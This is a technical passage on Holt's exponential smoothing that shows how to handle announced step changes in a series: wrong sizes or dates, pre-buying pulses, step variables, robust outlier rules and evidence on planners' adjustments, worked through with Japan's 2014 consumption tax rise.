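Suppose the forecaster enters a step of D* when the true size is D. Holt's equations are linear, so the method behaves as if an unannounced step of D − D* had occurred. Every later error is the uncorrected error multiplied by

1 − D*/D

and so is every departure of the trend from its true value. With a true step of 50:

| Size entered | Error, period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Furthest the trend gets from 2 |
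|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 15 | −5.5 | −14.7 | −16.3 | 15 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.5 | −2.8 | −7.3 | −8.1 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 3 | −1.1 | −2.9 | −3.3 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 75 | −25 | −7.5 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 8.1 | −4.5 |
| 100 | −50 | −15 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 16.3 | −11 |

On a series without noise, the correction therefore helps whenever D* lies between 0 and 2D. At 2D the errors are as large as with no correction but have the opposite signs. If D* has the wrong sign, the errors are larger than with no correction.

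Correcting for a step of size D reduces the squared error it causes whenever the assumed size is between 0 and 2D, so even a rough estimate can help. The squared error that remains is proportional to the square of the error in the assumed size. A size that is 20 per cent off therefore leaves only 4 per cent of the squared error that the step would have caused, and half the true size removes three quarters of it. Random noise adds the same amount to the average squared error with or without the correction, so the range still holds on average. In a single noisy series, chance can make a good correction increase the error or a poor one reduce it.

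The prediction interval should also account for uncertainty about the size of the step. If one-step errors have a standard deviation of 10, and the error in the estimate of D is independent of them and also has a standard deviation of 10, the forecast error for the step period has a standard deviation of 14.1, the square root of 100 + 100. Adding a constant to the forecasts does not widen the software's intervals, so they will be too narrow.

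### When the date is wrong

Suppose the forecaster enters the right size, but the step comes one period late. The forecast for period 1 is 152 and the observation is 102, so the error is −50. The level becomes 127 and the trend −8. The forecast for period 2 is 119 and the observation is 154, so the error is +35. The next errors are 20.5, 9.2 and 1.6. A one-period pulse of −50 would produce the same errors, because the series was 50 below its expected path for one period.

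The squared one-step errors add up to about 4,290 with the badly timed correction, about 20 per cent more than the 3,570 without one. With correct timing the total would have been zero. If the only risk is a delay of one period, the correction is worth making when the chance of an on-time step is above about one in six. If the risk is that the step never happens, the step needs to be more likely than not. In that second case, the correction that minimises expected squared error is the size of the step times its probability, so 40 for a step of 50 with an 80 per cent chance. A planner may still prefer two separate forecasts, one with the step and one without, to a single forecast of 142 that is certain to be wrong either way.

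The forecaster can avoid nearly all of the damage from a delay by saving the level and trend before the step date. In the example these are 100 and 2. When the observation of 102 arrives, the forecaster restores the saved values and reruns period 1 without the step. The error is zero, the level becomes 102 and the trend stays at 2. The step moves to period 2, and the forecast for that period becomes 154. The original forecast for period 1 was wrong, but the error no longer affects the estimates. Forecasters who subtract the step from the data don't need saved values, since they can change the date in their list of steps and rerun the history.

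A step that comes early has the opposite effect and makes the forecast too high. The observation in period 1 is 152 against a forecast of 102, and the method's forecast for period 2 is 139. The program then adds the planned 50, which gives 189. The remedy is the same, with the step moved to period 1.

The forecaster has to decide from a noisy observation whether the step has arrived. A simple rule is to pick whichever of the two forecasts, 102 or 152, is closer to the observation. If one-step errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, this rule picks the wrong forecast about once in 160 times. For a step of 20 it is wrong about one time in six, so it is better to keep the saved values and wait for another observation.

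Governments sometimes change the dates of scheduled tax rises. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Japan's Consumption Tax Increase* (2014), Japanese law provided for a rise in the consumption tax to 10 per cent in October 2015. Unayama's *Lessons from the 2014 Consumption Tax Rate Increase* later described the rise as scheduled for April 2017 and said the government was discussing whether to postpone it again.

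### Japan's consumption tax in April 2014

Japan raised the tax from 5 to 8 per cent on schedule on 1 April 2014. If shops pass it on in full, the price of a taxed item rises by a factor of 1.08/1.05, or 2.9 per cent. Unayama writes that the tax has a single rate and few exempt items, and that sellers are under strong pressure to pass it on. But items that the tax does not directly affect, mainly rents and medical and school fees, make up 29 per cent of the consumer price index without fresh food, according to a calculation that the Bank of Japan published in March 2014 and the Statistics Bureau of Japan reprints in *Notes on the results of the CPI*. Full pass-through would therefore raise that index by 0.71×2.9, or about 2.0 per cent.

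The step also came in two parts, because electricity, gas and some telephone bills kept the old rate in April and moved to the new one in May. Items under such transitional rules have a weight of about 10 per cent, which reduces the April effect by about 0.3 percentage points. For the whole index including fresh food, the Bank estimated an effect of 1.9 percentage points in April and 2.1 in full. Because the index was close to 100 a year earlier, the step was roughly 1.9 index points in April and another 0.2 in May.

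The official index (2010 = 100) stood at 101.0 in March, up 1.6 per cent over the year, according to the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT). JILPT's *Recent Statistical Survey Reports, May 2014* (2014) gives 103.1 for April, and the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *News Bulletin July 1, 2014* (2014) gives 103.5 for May. The calculation below starts from March's level of 101.0 and a trend of 0.13 a month, the average rise over the past year, and uses the usual α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. The last two rows are forecasts made in May for two and four months ahead. The actual July index comes from JILPT, and the September one from JILPT's *Recent Statistical Survey Reports, October 2014* (2014).

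| Month forecast | Made in | Actual | No correction | Corrected, 1.9 then 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | March | 103.1 | 101.1 | 103.0 |
| May | April | 103.5 | 102.6 | 103.4 |
| July | May | 103.4 | 104.5 | 103.8 |
| September | May | 103.9 | 105.9 | 104.1 |

After May, the uncorrected trend is 0.70 a month, or inflation of about 8 per cent a year. The corrected trend is 0.16 a month. The September forecast is 2.0 too high without the correction and 0.2 too high with it.

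The shape of the ramp hardly mattered. Entering the full 2.1 in April gives forecasts of 103.7 for July and 104.0 for September, which are slightly closer. The size of the correction mattered more. A forecaster who applied 2.9 per cent to the whole index would have had a falling trend by May and a September forecast of 103.3, which is 0.6 too low. Four forecasts of one series are limited evidence. The index is not seasonally adjusted, nobody fitted the constants to it, and a forecast of no change from May would have missed by only 0.1 in July and 0.4 in September. The correction stopped Holt's method from forecasting a burst of inflation, but the method still did not forecast Japanese prices particularly well.

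### Buying ahead of the date

An announced price rise affects sales before it happens. Japan's Cabinet Office attributed weak consumption in May 2014 to a reaction after "a last-minute rise in demand" before the tax increase. A UK government note, *Japan* (2014), reports that household spending in April was 4.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, the largest drop since the earthquake of March 2011. It also reports that people spent much less on big items such as white goods because they had already bought them.

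Suppose a product's sales have a level of 100 and a trend of 2 per period, and a price rise in period 2 will permanently reduce them by 10. Customers also bring forward purchases of 20 from period 2 to period 1. Sales in periods 1 to 4 are then 122, 74, 96 and 98. A forecaster who compares periods 1 and 2 sees a fall of 48, almost five times the lasting effect, because the purchases brought forward raise sales in period 1 and lower them in period 2.

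Correcting only for the lasting step of −10 leaves the rest of the change in the level and trend estimates. The error in period 1 is 20, which raises the trend to 6. The error in period 2 is −34, which lowers the trend to −0.8. The forecasts for periods 3 and 4 are then 5.8 and 4.5 too low, even though the correction used the right size and date for the step.

Purchases that customers bring forward cause a pulse, which needs a slightly different correction from a step. The forecaster adds a known pulse of size P to the forecast, giving ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + P, and computes the error against that total, but leaves P out of the new level because the effect does not last. In the example, P is 20 in period 1 and −20 in period 2, when the step of −10 also applies. With both corrections, every error is zero.

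The size of the pulse is usually much harder to know than the size of the step. If nothing is known about it, the forecaster can treat the two disturbed months as missing, moving the level forward by the trend each month and adding the step on its date, without correcting for forecast errors. In the example, this gives a level of 94 after period 2 and a correct forecast of 96 for period 3. This discards two months of information. Gardner describes a refinement by Wright, who gives missing observations no weight and adjusts the weights of the observations after the gap.

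Firms that frequently raise prices can learn from earlier rises how sales respond. Carreno and Madinaveitia's *A modification of time series forecasting methods for handling announced price increases* (1990) deals with frequent but irregular increases, as in an economy with high inflation. They adjusted the sales data with moving indices before smoothing, and then modified the forecast to match. Gardner compares their index to a seasonal one, except that it represents the effect of a price rise instead of the effect of a month such as December.

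It can also be hard to tell when the reaction is over. Japanese workers' households spent 6.9 per cent less in real terms in April 2014 than a year earlier, 8.8 per cent less in May and still 7.3 per cent less in September, according to official figures that JILPT reprints. Households would not normally take six months to use up most goods bought in March, so part of the drop was probably a lasting step in spending, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the tax rate alone. A forecaster who had allowed for a dip only in April and May would have seen the rest of the drop as forecast errors, which would have lowered the trend estimate.

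## Estimating a step from the data

A forecaster often knows when a step will happen but not how large it will be. For example, a government announces the date of a tax rise, but the effect on sales depends on how buyers respond. The forecaster then has to estimate the size from the data, with only one or two observations after the step at first.

### Resetting the level

The simplest method takes the first observation after the step as the new level and leaves the trend as it was:

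ℓₜ = yₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁

This is the same as setting α to 1 and β to 0 for one period. In the running example, the observation is 152, so the level becomes 152, the trend stays at 2 and the next forecast is 154, which is correct. The forecast for the step period is still off by 50.

The reset also puts all the noise in that one observation into the level. Suppose a temporary disturbance makes the first observation 162. The level becomes 162 and the forecast for period 2 is 164, which is 10 too high. A forecaster who knew that the step was 50 would have a level of 157, a trend of 4 and a forecast of 161, which is 7 too high. Six periods ahead, the reset is more accurate because it freezes the trend, which keeps the disturbance out of it. The reset gives 174 and the known step size gives 181, while the actual value is 164.

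The same pattern holds on average for a straight line plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. One-step forecast errors have a standard deviation of 13.1 when the forecaster knows the size of the step, and 14.3 when the forecast is made right after a reset. For six-step forecasts, the standard deviations are 22.0 and 20.1.

Resetting the level to the first observation after a step works badly when that observation is unusual for a known reason. In the earlier example of customers buying ahead of a price rise, sales were 122, 74, 96 and 98. A reset to 74 gives a forecast of 76 for the next period, which is 20 too low. Waiting one period and resetting to 96 works better.

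### Weighing a guess against the first observation

The forecaster usually has some idea of the size of the step. Let D₀ be this guess and τ² the variance of its error. A planner who is about 95 per cent sure that the step will be between 20 and 60 has D₀ = 40 and τ of about 10. Let F be the variance of one-step-ahead forecast errors in periods without a step.

The forecast for the step period is ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + D₀. Its error has two independent sources, the error in the guess and the usual forecast error, so its variance is τ² + F. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the part that comes from the guess is a share

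w = τ²/(F + τ²)

of the whole error. That part belongs entirely in the level. Holt's method divides the remaining share, 1−w, in the usual way, so the updates are

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + D₀ + (α(1−w) + w)·eₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβ(1−w)·eₜ

With D₀ = 40, F = 25 and τ² = 100, w is 0.8. The forecast is 142 and the observation is 152, so the error is 10. The level rises by 0.5×0.2 + 0.8 = 0.9 of the error, to 151, and the trend rises by 0.2×0.2 = 0.04 of it, to 2.4. A forecaster who treated the guess as exact would have a level of 147 and a trend of 4. The six-period forecast is 165.4 with the estimated step and 171 with the guess treated as exact, against an actual value of 164.

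| Standard deviation of the guess (τ) | w | New level | New trend | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (treated as exact) | 0 | 147 | 4 | 151 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 149.5 | 3 | 152.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 151 | 2.4 | 153.4 |
| Very large | 1 | 152 | 2 | 154 |

The first row is the correction for a step of given size, and the last is the level reset. The data here contain no noise, so the forecasts improve as the forecaster trusts the guess less. If the step had been 40 and the other 10 temporary noise, the correct level would have been 142, and the first row would have come closest.

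The forecaster needs this special update only once, after which ordinary updating is good enough. The first observation changes the estimate of the step to 40 + 0.8×10 = 48 and reduces the variance of its error from 100 to 20. Under the state-space model behind Holt's method, the remaining error in the step estimate causes errors in the level and the trend that mostly cancel in the next forecast, whose error variance is 26.8 instead of 25.

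### A step variable in the state-space model

Later observations also carry information about the size of the step, and a step variable is the standard way to use them. *Models with Regressor Variables* (2008), a chapter of the book on the state-space framework by Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, covers 0/1 variables both for planned changes, such as new legislation, and for unusual events that people recognise only afterwards. With a step variable zₜ, Holt's model becomes

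yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + D·zₜ + εₜ

The equations for the level and trend stay as they were. The program chooses D together with α, β and the starting values, normally by maximum likelihood. For fixed smoothing constants the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let u₁, u₂, … be the errors that the uncorrected method makes from the step date onwards, and v₁, v₂, … the errors it would make after an unannounced step of 1 on a noiseless series. These are the errors from the step of 50 divided by 50, so they run 1, 0.3, −0.11, −0.29 and so on. Correcting for a step of size D turns each error into uₜ − D·vₜ, and the sum of squares is smallest when

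D = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

The estimate is therefore the coefficient from an ordinary regression of the errors on the pattern that a unit step leaves in them. In the noisy series of the previous section, the observations after a step of 50 are 155, 152 and 158, and the uncorrected errors are 53, 10.9 and −3.3. The estimate is 53 after one observation, 51.6 after two and 51.4 after three.

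With only one observation after the step, the estimated step equals the whole forecast error. The corrected error is therefore zero, so the level equals the observation and the trend does not change. A step variable at the end of the data is equivalent to a level reset.

With the example's constants, waiting for more data improves the estimate only slightly. The variance of the estimate is F divided by v₁² + v₂² + …, and that sum never exceeds 1.43. The standard deviation of the estimate starts equal to that of a one-step error and never falls below 0.84 times that value. In this model every shock moves the level permanently, so observations long after the step carry little information about the level at the time of the step. With both constants at 0.1 the level moves less, and the standard deviation eventually falls to 0.44 times that of a one-step error.

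The column can contain values other than zero and one. For Japan's 2014 tax rise, a column with 0.9 in April and 1 from May onwards would set the timing from the tax rules and leave the total effect to be estimated from the data.

### When a regressor moves the level

Osman and King (2015), in *A new approach to forecasting based on exponential smoothing with independent regressors*, start from Holt's equations. The level rises each period by the trend times the passage of time, which is always 1. They replace the passage of time with the change in some other variable, such as a price, so the trend becomes the change in the level per unit of that variable. A model can have several of these variables, and time can be one of them. With time and a step variable, it is

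yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + D·(zₜ − zₜ₋₁) + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + D·(zₜ − zₜ₋₁) + α·εₜ

A step variable changes by 1 on the step date and by 0 in every other period, so D is added to the level once and stays there. If D is constant, this model is equivalent to the one with D·zₜ, because the level here equals the other model's level plus D·zₜ.

Osman and King also let the coefficient vary. After each error, a variable's coefficient changes by a fixed fraction of the error divided by the change in the variable. This means dividing by zero when the variable has not changed, and it produces extreme values when the change is tiny. In such periods they leave the coefficient unchanged and add up the errors, then use the sum at the next sufficiently large change.

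This flexibility does not help with a single step, because the step variable changes only once and the model no longer uses D by the time the first error has corrected it. With a price that rises once a year, saving the errors could do harm, because the next correction to the price coefficient would use the sum of about twelve monthly errors, most of them unrelated to the price. The rule makes more sense for variables that drift slightly every period.

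Their accuracy test used twelve simulated series of 288 observations. Each series was 100 plus a coefficient times a variable, plus noise. The variable grew steadily, accelerated or followed a cycle. The coefficient jumped occasionally between 0.5 and 0.6, rose slowly or followed a wave. They fitted seven models to the first 168 observations and made one-step forecasts of the other 120.

| Model | Average MASE | Average squared error |
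|---|---|---|
| Osman and King, varying coefficient | 0.650 | 0.227 |
| Damped trend, no regressor | 0.661 | 0.231 |
| Holt, no regressor | 0.663 | 0.231 |
| Hyndman and colleagues, fixed coefficient | 0.728 | 0.235 |
| Osman and King, fixed coefficient | 0.729 | 0.235 |
| Simple smoothing, no regressor | 1.050 | 0.339 |
| Linear regression | 13.90 | 41.8 |

The new model came first on four of the five accuracy measures. But its MASE was only 2 per cent below that of Holt's method, which did not use the variable, and it beat Holt's method on seven of the twelve series. The two fixed-coefficient models score almost the same because they are the same model. None of the twelve series had a step variable, so the test provides little evidence about one-off steps, but it does show that Holt's method follows a smoothly changing influence quite well without any data on it.

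### Hyndman's objection, and ARIMA errors

Hyndman has since criticised the regressor models from his own book. R-bloggers' *Exponential smoothing and regressors*, a repost of an article from his blog, calls them "never forecastable". Roughly, a model is forecastable if its forecasts eventually stop depending on the values it started from, and Hyndman compares the property to invertibility in ARIMA models. The level and trend meet this condition because each error corrects them. A fixed regression coefficient doesn't, because errors never change it, so a wrong starting value is never corrected.

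This objection seems much weaker for one-off steps than for regressors in general. If a price changes every month, a wrong coefficient causes a new error every month. A step variable changes only once, so an error in D acts like a small unannounced step, which the level and trend absorb within a few periods.

Hyndman thought that Osman's version avoided the problem but was messier and harder to interpret, though he knew of nothing better. His own choice was regression with autoregressive moving average errors, in which the regression explains the known effects and an ARIMA-type model describes whatever is left:

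yₜ = D·zₜ + nₜ

If n follows the ARIMA(0,2,2) model, this is again Holt's method with a step variable. This form is useful in practice because most statistical software can fit the regression and report a standard error for D. Automatic ARIMA programs may choose a number of differences other than two, though, and then the forecasts no longer match Holt's.

Hyndman told readers not to expect regressors in the exponential smoothing function of his R package, but other software has them. Svetunkov (2026), in *Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model*, describes an R function that combines exponential smoothing, ARIMA and regression in one state-space model with a single source of error. According to its documentation (*adam function*), the first column of the data is the series to forecast and the others are explanatory variables. The user can include all of these variables, let the program select some,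 or let their coefficients adapt over time. For one known step, the natural choice is to include a column for the step and keep its coefficient fixed.

### Events that recur

When similar events recur, earlier ones can show how large the next will be. Carreno and Madinaveitia's *A modification of time series forecasting methods for handling announced price increases* does this with a price-rise index, which the forecaster can smooth from one event to the next. Suppose that sales in the last month before a price rise are 122, against a forecast of 102. The ratio is 1.20. If the index for such months stood at 1.10 and its smoothing constant is 0.3, the new index is 0.3×1.20 + 0.7×1.10 = 1.13. The forecaster divides the sales of such a month by the index before smoothing them, and multiplies the forecast for the last month before the next price rise by the index.

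An index of this kind suits the temporary rush before a rise and the dip after it. For the lasting step, past events can provide D₀ and τ² for the weighted update. Suppose that three earlier price rises of about the same size changed sales by 34, 46 and 40. Their average, 40, is D₀. Their variance is 36, but part of that is estimation error, which has a variance of at least 17.5 with F = 25 and the example's constants. That leaves about 18.5 for real differences between events. Adding the variance of the average, 36/3 = 12, gives a τ² of about 30 and a w of 0.55, so about half of the error is attributed to the size of the step. This is only a rough guide, because three events are too few to measure a variance well.

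### Cutting back large errors

If the date of a step is unknown, the cause of a large forecast error is unknown too. One option is to limit the error's effect, as Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010) do in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing* by cleaning each observation before Holt's equations use it. They leave an observation unchanged if its one-step forecast error is within k times the usual size. Otherwise, they move it toward the forecast until the error is exactly k times the usual size. They set k to 2.

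The usual size of the errors, σ, is a running estimate. Its update uses a function that stops growing beyond two σ, so one huge error cannot inflate it much. The method also uses a measure that limits the influence of large errors to choose α and β, and takes the starting level and trend from medians.

The robust method works very well on pulses. In one-period-ahead forecasts of 1,000 series simulated from a model with a slowly changing level and trend, the mean squared error on clean data was 1.76 for the ordinary Holt method and 1.86 for the robust one. When on average 5 per cent of the observations were large upward outliers, the errors were 32.26 and 2.21. The outliers also cut the average α selected by the ordinary method from 0.36 to 0.14, while the robust method's average α fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. On Canadian sales of telephone extensions, where a price promotion had distorted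 the last two months of the data, the robust method reduced the mean squared error over the next five months from 2,423 to 37.

A real step begins with the same large error, and the rule cuts that back too. Gelper and colleagues acknowledge that the first few observations after a level shift will look like outliers. In the running example, σ starts at 5. In their simulations, σ² moves a fifth of the way towards its new value each period, and an error beyond the threshold raises σ² by 30 per cent.

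| Period | Observation | Forecast | Error | Threshold | Error used | New trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 102 | 50 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 154 | 112.0 | 42.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 156 | 125.4 | 30.6 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 158 | 142.7 | 15.3 | 17.0 | 15.3 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 160 | 163.3 | −3.3 | 15.7 | −3.3 | 12.3 |
| 6 | 162 | 173.9 | −11.9 | 17.7 | −11.9 | 9.9 |

The rule cuts back three errors in a row. In period 2 the forecast is 42 too low, compared with 15 for the ordinary method, and the sum of squared errors over the first eight periods is about two thirds larger. The step still enters the trend, but gradually, as if it were a ramp. The trend peaks two periods later, at 12.9 instead of 15, and the six-period forecast made in period 5 is 63 too high.

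A larger k shortens the delay but weakens the protection against pulses. Crevits and Croux, in *Forecasting using Robust Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trend and Seasonal Components*, use k = 3, which in this example would cut back two errors instead of three. They extended the rule to damped and seasonal methods and tested it on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. The average percentage error, with each error divided by the average of the forecast and the actual value, was 9.5 for the robust version and 8.5 for the ordinary one at one period ahead, and 15.3 and 14.7 at six periods ahead. The median errors were almost equal, so most of the difference in the averages came from a minority of series. Some of those may well have contained genuine shifts that the robust version treated as outliers. Crevits and Croux recommend checking each series for outliers and using the robust method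 only on those that have them.

Newer work on outliers has the same limitation. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) gives each observation its own shift parameter, which is non-zero only for outliers, and outliers have no influence on the estimated state. This is right for a pulse, but a step would need a non-zero shift for each observation after it, and the paper leaves shocks that carry over into later periods to future research. *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026) chooses the outliers and the smoothed values in a single optimisation, mainly for simple smoothing, and notes that the formulation extends to double smoothing.

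### Searching for steps

Other methods try to identify the type of disturbance. Kirkendall (1992), in *Monitoring for outliers and level shifts in kalman filter implementations of exponential smoothing*, assumes that each observation comes from one of three models (steady, outlier or level shift) and compares four criteria for choosing between them. An outlier and a level shift look the same at first, so any such method needs at least one more observation or has to rely on how common each type has been in the past.

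Bejda and Cipra (2015), in *Exponential Smoothing Based on L-Estimation*, look for long runs on one side of the current estimate. If nothing has changed, each observation is equally likely to fall above or below the median. They count the number S of the last k observations that lie above it and compute

(2S − k)/√k

A value outside a limit set by simulation indicates a level shift, and the procedure restarts from the start of the run. If every observation in the run is above the median, S equals k and the statistic is √k, so with a limit of 2, detection takes five observations. A step of 500 takes as long to detect as a step of 5, because the test uses only the signs of the differences. A single pulse cannot trigger the test, but five periods is nearly the whole of a short forecast horizon.

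Koehler and colleagues add terms to the state-space model for a pulse, a level shift and a transitory change, and propose a way to identify which disturbance has occurred. They compared models with and without these terms on simulated and real series, varying the position of the disturbance. An automatic version of the procedure improved the forecasts on both kinds of data.

A search like this can use the regression from the step-variable section. For each possible date, the program estimates the size of a step on that date and divides it by its standard error, then does the same for a pulse. If the largest ratio is above a cutoff, the program adds that term, refits the model and repeats the search. A related technique, step-indicator saturation, starts with a step variable for every date and keeps the significant ones. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes how Marczak and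 Proietti used it to find outliers and level shifts in seasonal series. They found that promptly detecting a shift near the end of the data can improve forecasts.

Mistakes near the end of the data also do the most harm. In a second paper on outliers, Chen and Liu (1993) cite earlier work showing that a pulse has little effect on point forecasts unless it falls close to the forecast origin, although it widens forecast intervals wherever it falls. An undetected step likewise harms point forecasts most when it is recent.

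### Letting α vary

Instead of classifying a disturbance, a method can respond faster when errors are large. James Taylor's smooth transition exponential smoothing, published in 2004, does this for simple smoothing by making α depend on another variable, V:

αₜ = 1/(1 + exp(a + c·Vₜ))

The formula keeps α between 0 and 1, and the forecaster fits a and c to past data. V is often the size of the latest forecast error. With a = 1.5 and c = −0.08, for example, an error of 5 gives an α of 0.25, while an error of 50 gives 0.92, which moves the level almost all the way to the new observation.

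If c is negative, the method reacts quickly to every large error, including pulses it should ignore. If c is positive, it ignores steps as well as pulses. A single value of c can't make the method follow steps and ignore pulses, so the choice depends on which kind of disturbance was typical in the past. This is consistent with Taylor's simulations, in which his method could beat fixed constants and older adaptive schemes when the fitting and test data both contained a level shift, or both contained an outlier. He also reported encouraging results on the monthly series of the M3 competition. Gardner, who had found little benefit in the earlier adaptive schemes, calls Taylor's the first to show credible gains in accuracy over fixed constants.

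If α varies in Holt's method, β has to fall when α rises. With α at 0.92 and β still at 0.4, a step of 50 would raise the trend from 2 to about 20. V can also be an indicator of a known step instead of an error. If it is 1 on the announced date of the step and 0 at all other times, and c is strongly negative, α rises to nearly 1 on that date alone. With β at zero in that period, the result is the level reset.

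### What knowing the date adds

The table compares one-step errors after the step of 50 on a noiseless series. The third row assumes the forecaster recognises the step from the second observation, estimates its size and reruns the history. The last row uses the guess of 40 with its weighted update.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Holt | 50 | 15 | −5.5 | −14.7 | −16.3 |
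| Cleaning rule, k = 2 | 50 | 42.0 | 30.6 | 15.3 | −3.3 |
| Step recognised in period 2 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Date known, level reset | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Date known, guess of 40 | 10 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Knowing only the date of a step lets the forecaster reset the method one period earlier than the best possible detection would. The earlier reset matters more at longer horizons, since a six-period forecast made in the period of the step is 35 too high with the ordinary method and correct after a reset. Only a guess at the size of the step can improve the forecast for the step period itself.

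Noise increases the advantage of knowing a step's date. Searching five years of monthly data for steps and pulses involves about 120 tests, and at the usual 5 per cent significance level about six of them would be significant by chance. Raising the cutoff from 2 to 3.5 standard errors reduces the expected number of false alarms to about 0.06, but the search is then unlikely to find a step smaller than about three times a typical one-step error, even with plenty of later data. A forecaster who knows the date can correct for smaller steps because no search is needed.

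Under the state-space model, a level reset leaves the same later errors as an unannounced step the size of the noise in the first observation. If the actual step is twice the typical one-step error, the reset removes three quarters of the squared error that the step would cause in later forecasts. If the step is only as large as a typical error, the reset leaves as much squared error on average as ignoring the step would, and knowing the date helps only if the forecaster also has a reasonable guess at the size.

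## Evidence on the accuracy of step corrections

On a series without noise, entering a step of the right size on the right date removes every error the step would cause. Real series are noisy, and forecasters' estimates of the step's size or date are often slightly wrong, so the gain depends on how large the step is compared with the noise and how accurate those estimates are.

### Williams and Miller's test

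The most direct evidence is in *Level-adjusted exponential smoothing for modeling planned discontinuities*. Williams and Miller forecast 20 real series of expenses from Virginia's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes), using several existing methods and their own technique, which builds the planned change into the smoothing method. They then simulated various level shifts and updated the forecasts as the shifts occurred.

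Their technique gave more accurate updates than the alternatives when the shift occurred approximately as planned. It also made it easier to detect that a planned shift had not occurred. It could run automatically as long as the shift went to plan, and forecasters could easily change the forecast if their assumptions about the shift changed. Gardner recommends the technique over corrections made outside the method, provided the shift occurs approximately as planned, but gives no figure for the gain.

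Williams had proposed a similar technique in his doctoral dissertation in public administration, *Adjusting Holt-Winters Exponential Smoothing for External Intervention* (1994). It handles policy decisions that make a series rise or fall sharply for a brief period before it returns to roughly its old slope, so it covers ramps as well as steps. In the dissertation's empirical study, the adjustment improved accuracy when the planned shift actually occurred.

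The running example gives a rough idea of the gain from correcting inside the method instead of by hand. Suppose one-step errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a step of 50 arrives on time. A planner who adds 50 to the published forecast for the step period only is as accurate in that period as a forecaster who corrects inside the method. Over the next eleven periods, the planner's one-step forecasts have an RMSE of 14.0, compared with 10 for the in-method correction. If the forecaster enters 40 instead of 50, the RMSE is 10.2. With a step of 20, the planner's RMSE is 10.7, so correcting inside the method gains little when the step is small, even with a perfect plan.

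Because the shifts were simulated, part of the result follows from arithmetic. With fixed smoothing constants, an artificial step only adds its usual pattern of errors to those the method would have made anyway, and entering the right step removes that pattern. If the shift occurs exactly as planned, the in-method correction can therefore be less accurate than an uncorrected forecast only because of random noise. The test is more informative about plans that are slightly wrong, and about how easily forecasters can notice that a shift has not happened.

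Simulated shifts cannot show how often real plans are approximately right. Real policy changes may come late or in stages, and people may react before they take effect, as Japanese shoppers did in 2014. Expenses within one state's programme probably share many influences, such as enrolment, so 20 series from one agency are weaker evidence than 20 unrelated series.

### How well planners judge the size

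Companies' records of adjustments to their statistical forecasts give some idea of how good real plans are. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 one-period forecasts for 1,536 products from four companies. Three were manufacturers of pharmaceuticals, food and household products that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. Software produced the initial forecasts, mostly with variants of exponential smoothing, and staff then adjusted some of them to allow for promotions and other market information. The manufacturers adjusted between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts, and the retailer about 10 per cent.

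The table compares errors before and after the adjustments. The mean percentage errors exclude the most extreme 2 per cent of values. An adjustment is in the wrong direction if, for example, the planner raised a forecast that was already too high.

| | Adjusted forecasts | Mean % error, before | Mean % error, after | Median % error, before | Median % error, after | Wrong direction, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
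| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1 | 39.6 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 34.4 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1 | 64.9 | 21.2 | 43.2 | 50.6 |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 20.9 | 20.5 |

Downward adjustments improved accuracy on every measure. The manufacturers' upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error but raised the mean, because some were far too large. Before these upward adjustments, the median forecast was 9.8 per cent below actual sales, and afterwards it was 9.4 per cent above. This suggests adjustments about half as large would have been roughly unbiased. The journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), also reports that upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones and more often in the wrong direction, and attributes this to a general bias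 towards optimism.

The retailer's upward adjustments were too high as forecasts because they were partly stock targets. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, explain that its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. A step entered into Holt's method should be the expected effect on sales, with any safety margin added afterwards.

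Fildes and Goodwin report an average improvement of 3.6 percentage points at the three manufacturers, which combines a gain of about 20 points on downward adjustments with a loss of about 10 on upward ones. They say the improvement would have been over 20 points if the manufacturers had made only downward adjustments. That figure seems to cover only the forecasts the manufacturers would still have adjusted. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts they actually adjusted, the gain would be about 9 points.

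A correction for a step helps when its size is between zero and twice the true size, and the same limits apply to planners' adjustments. An adjustment in the right direction that is too small therefore always helps. Of the manufacturers' upward and downward adjustments, 34 and 47 per cent respectively were in the right direction but too small, while 32 and 25 per cent were in the right direction but too large. On average, upward adjustments that were too large raised the percentage error by 8 points, while those in the wrong direction raised it by 44.

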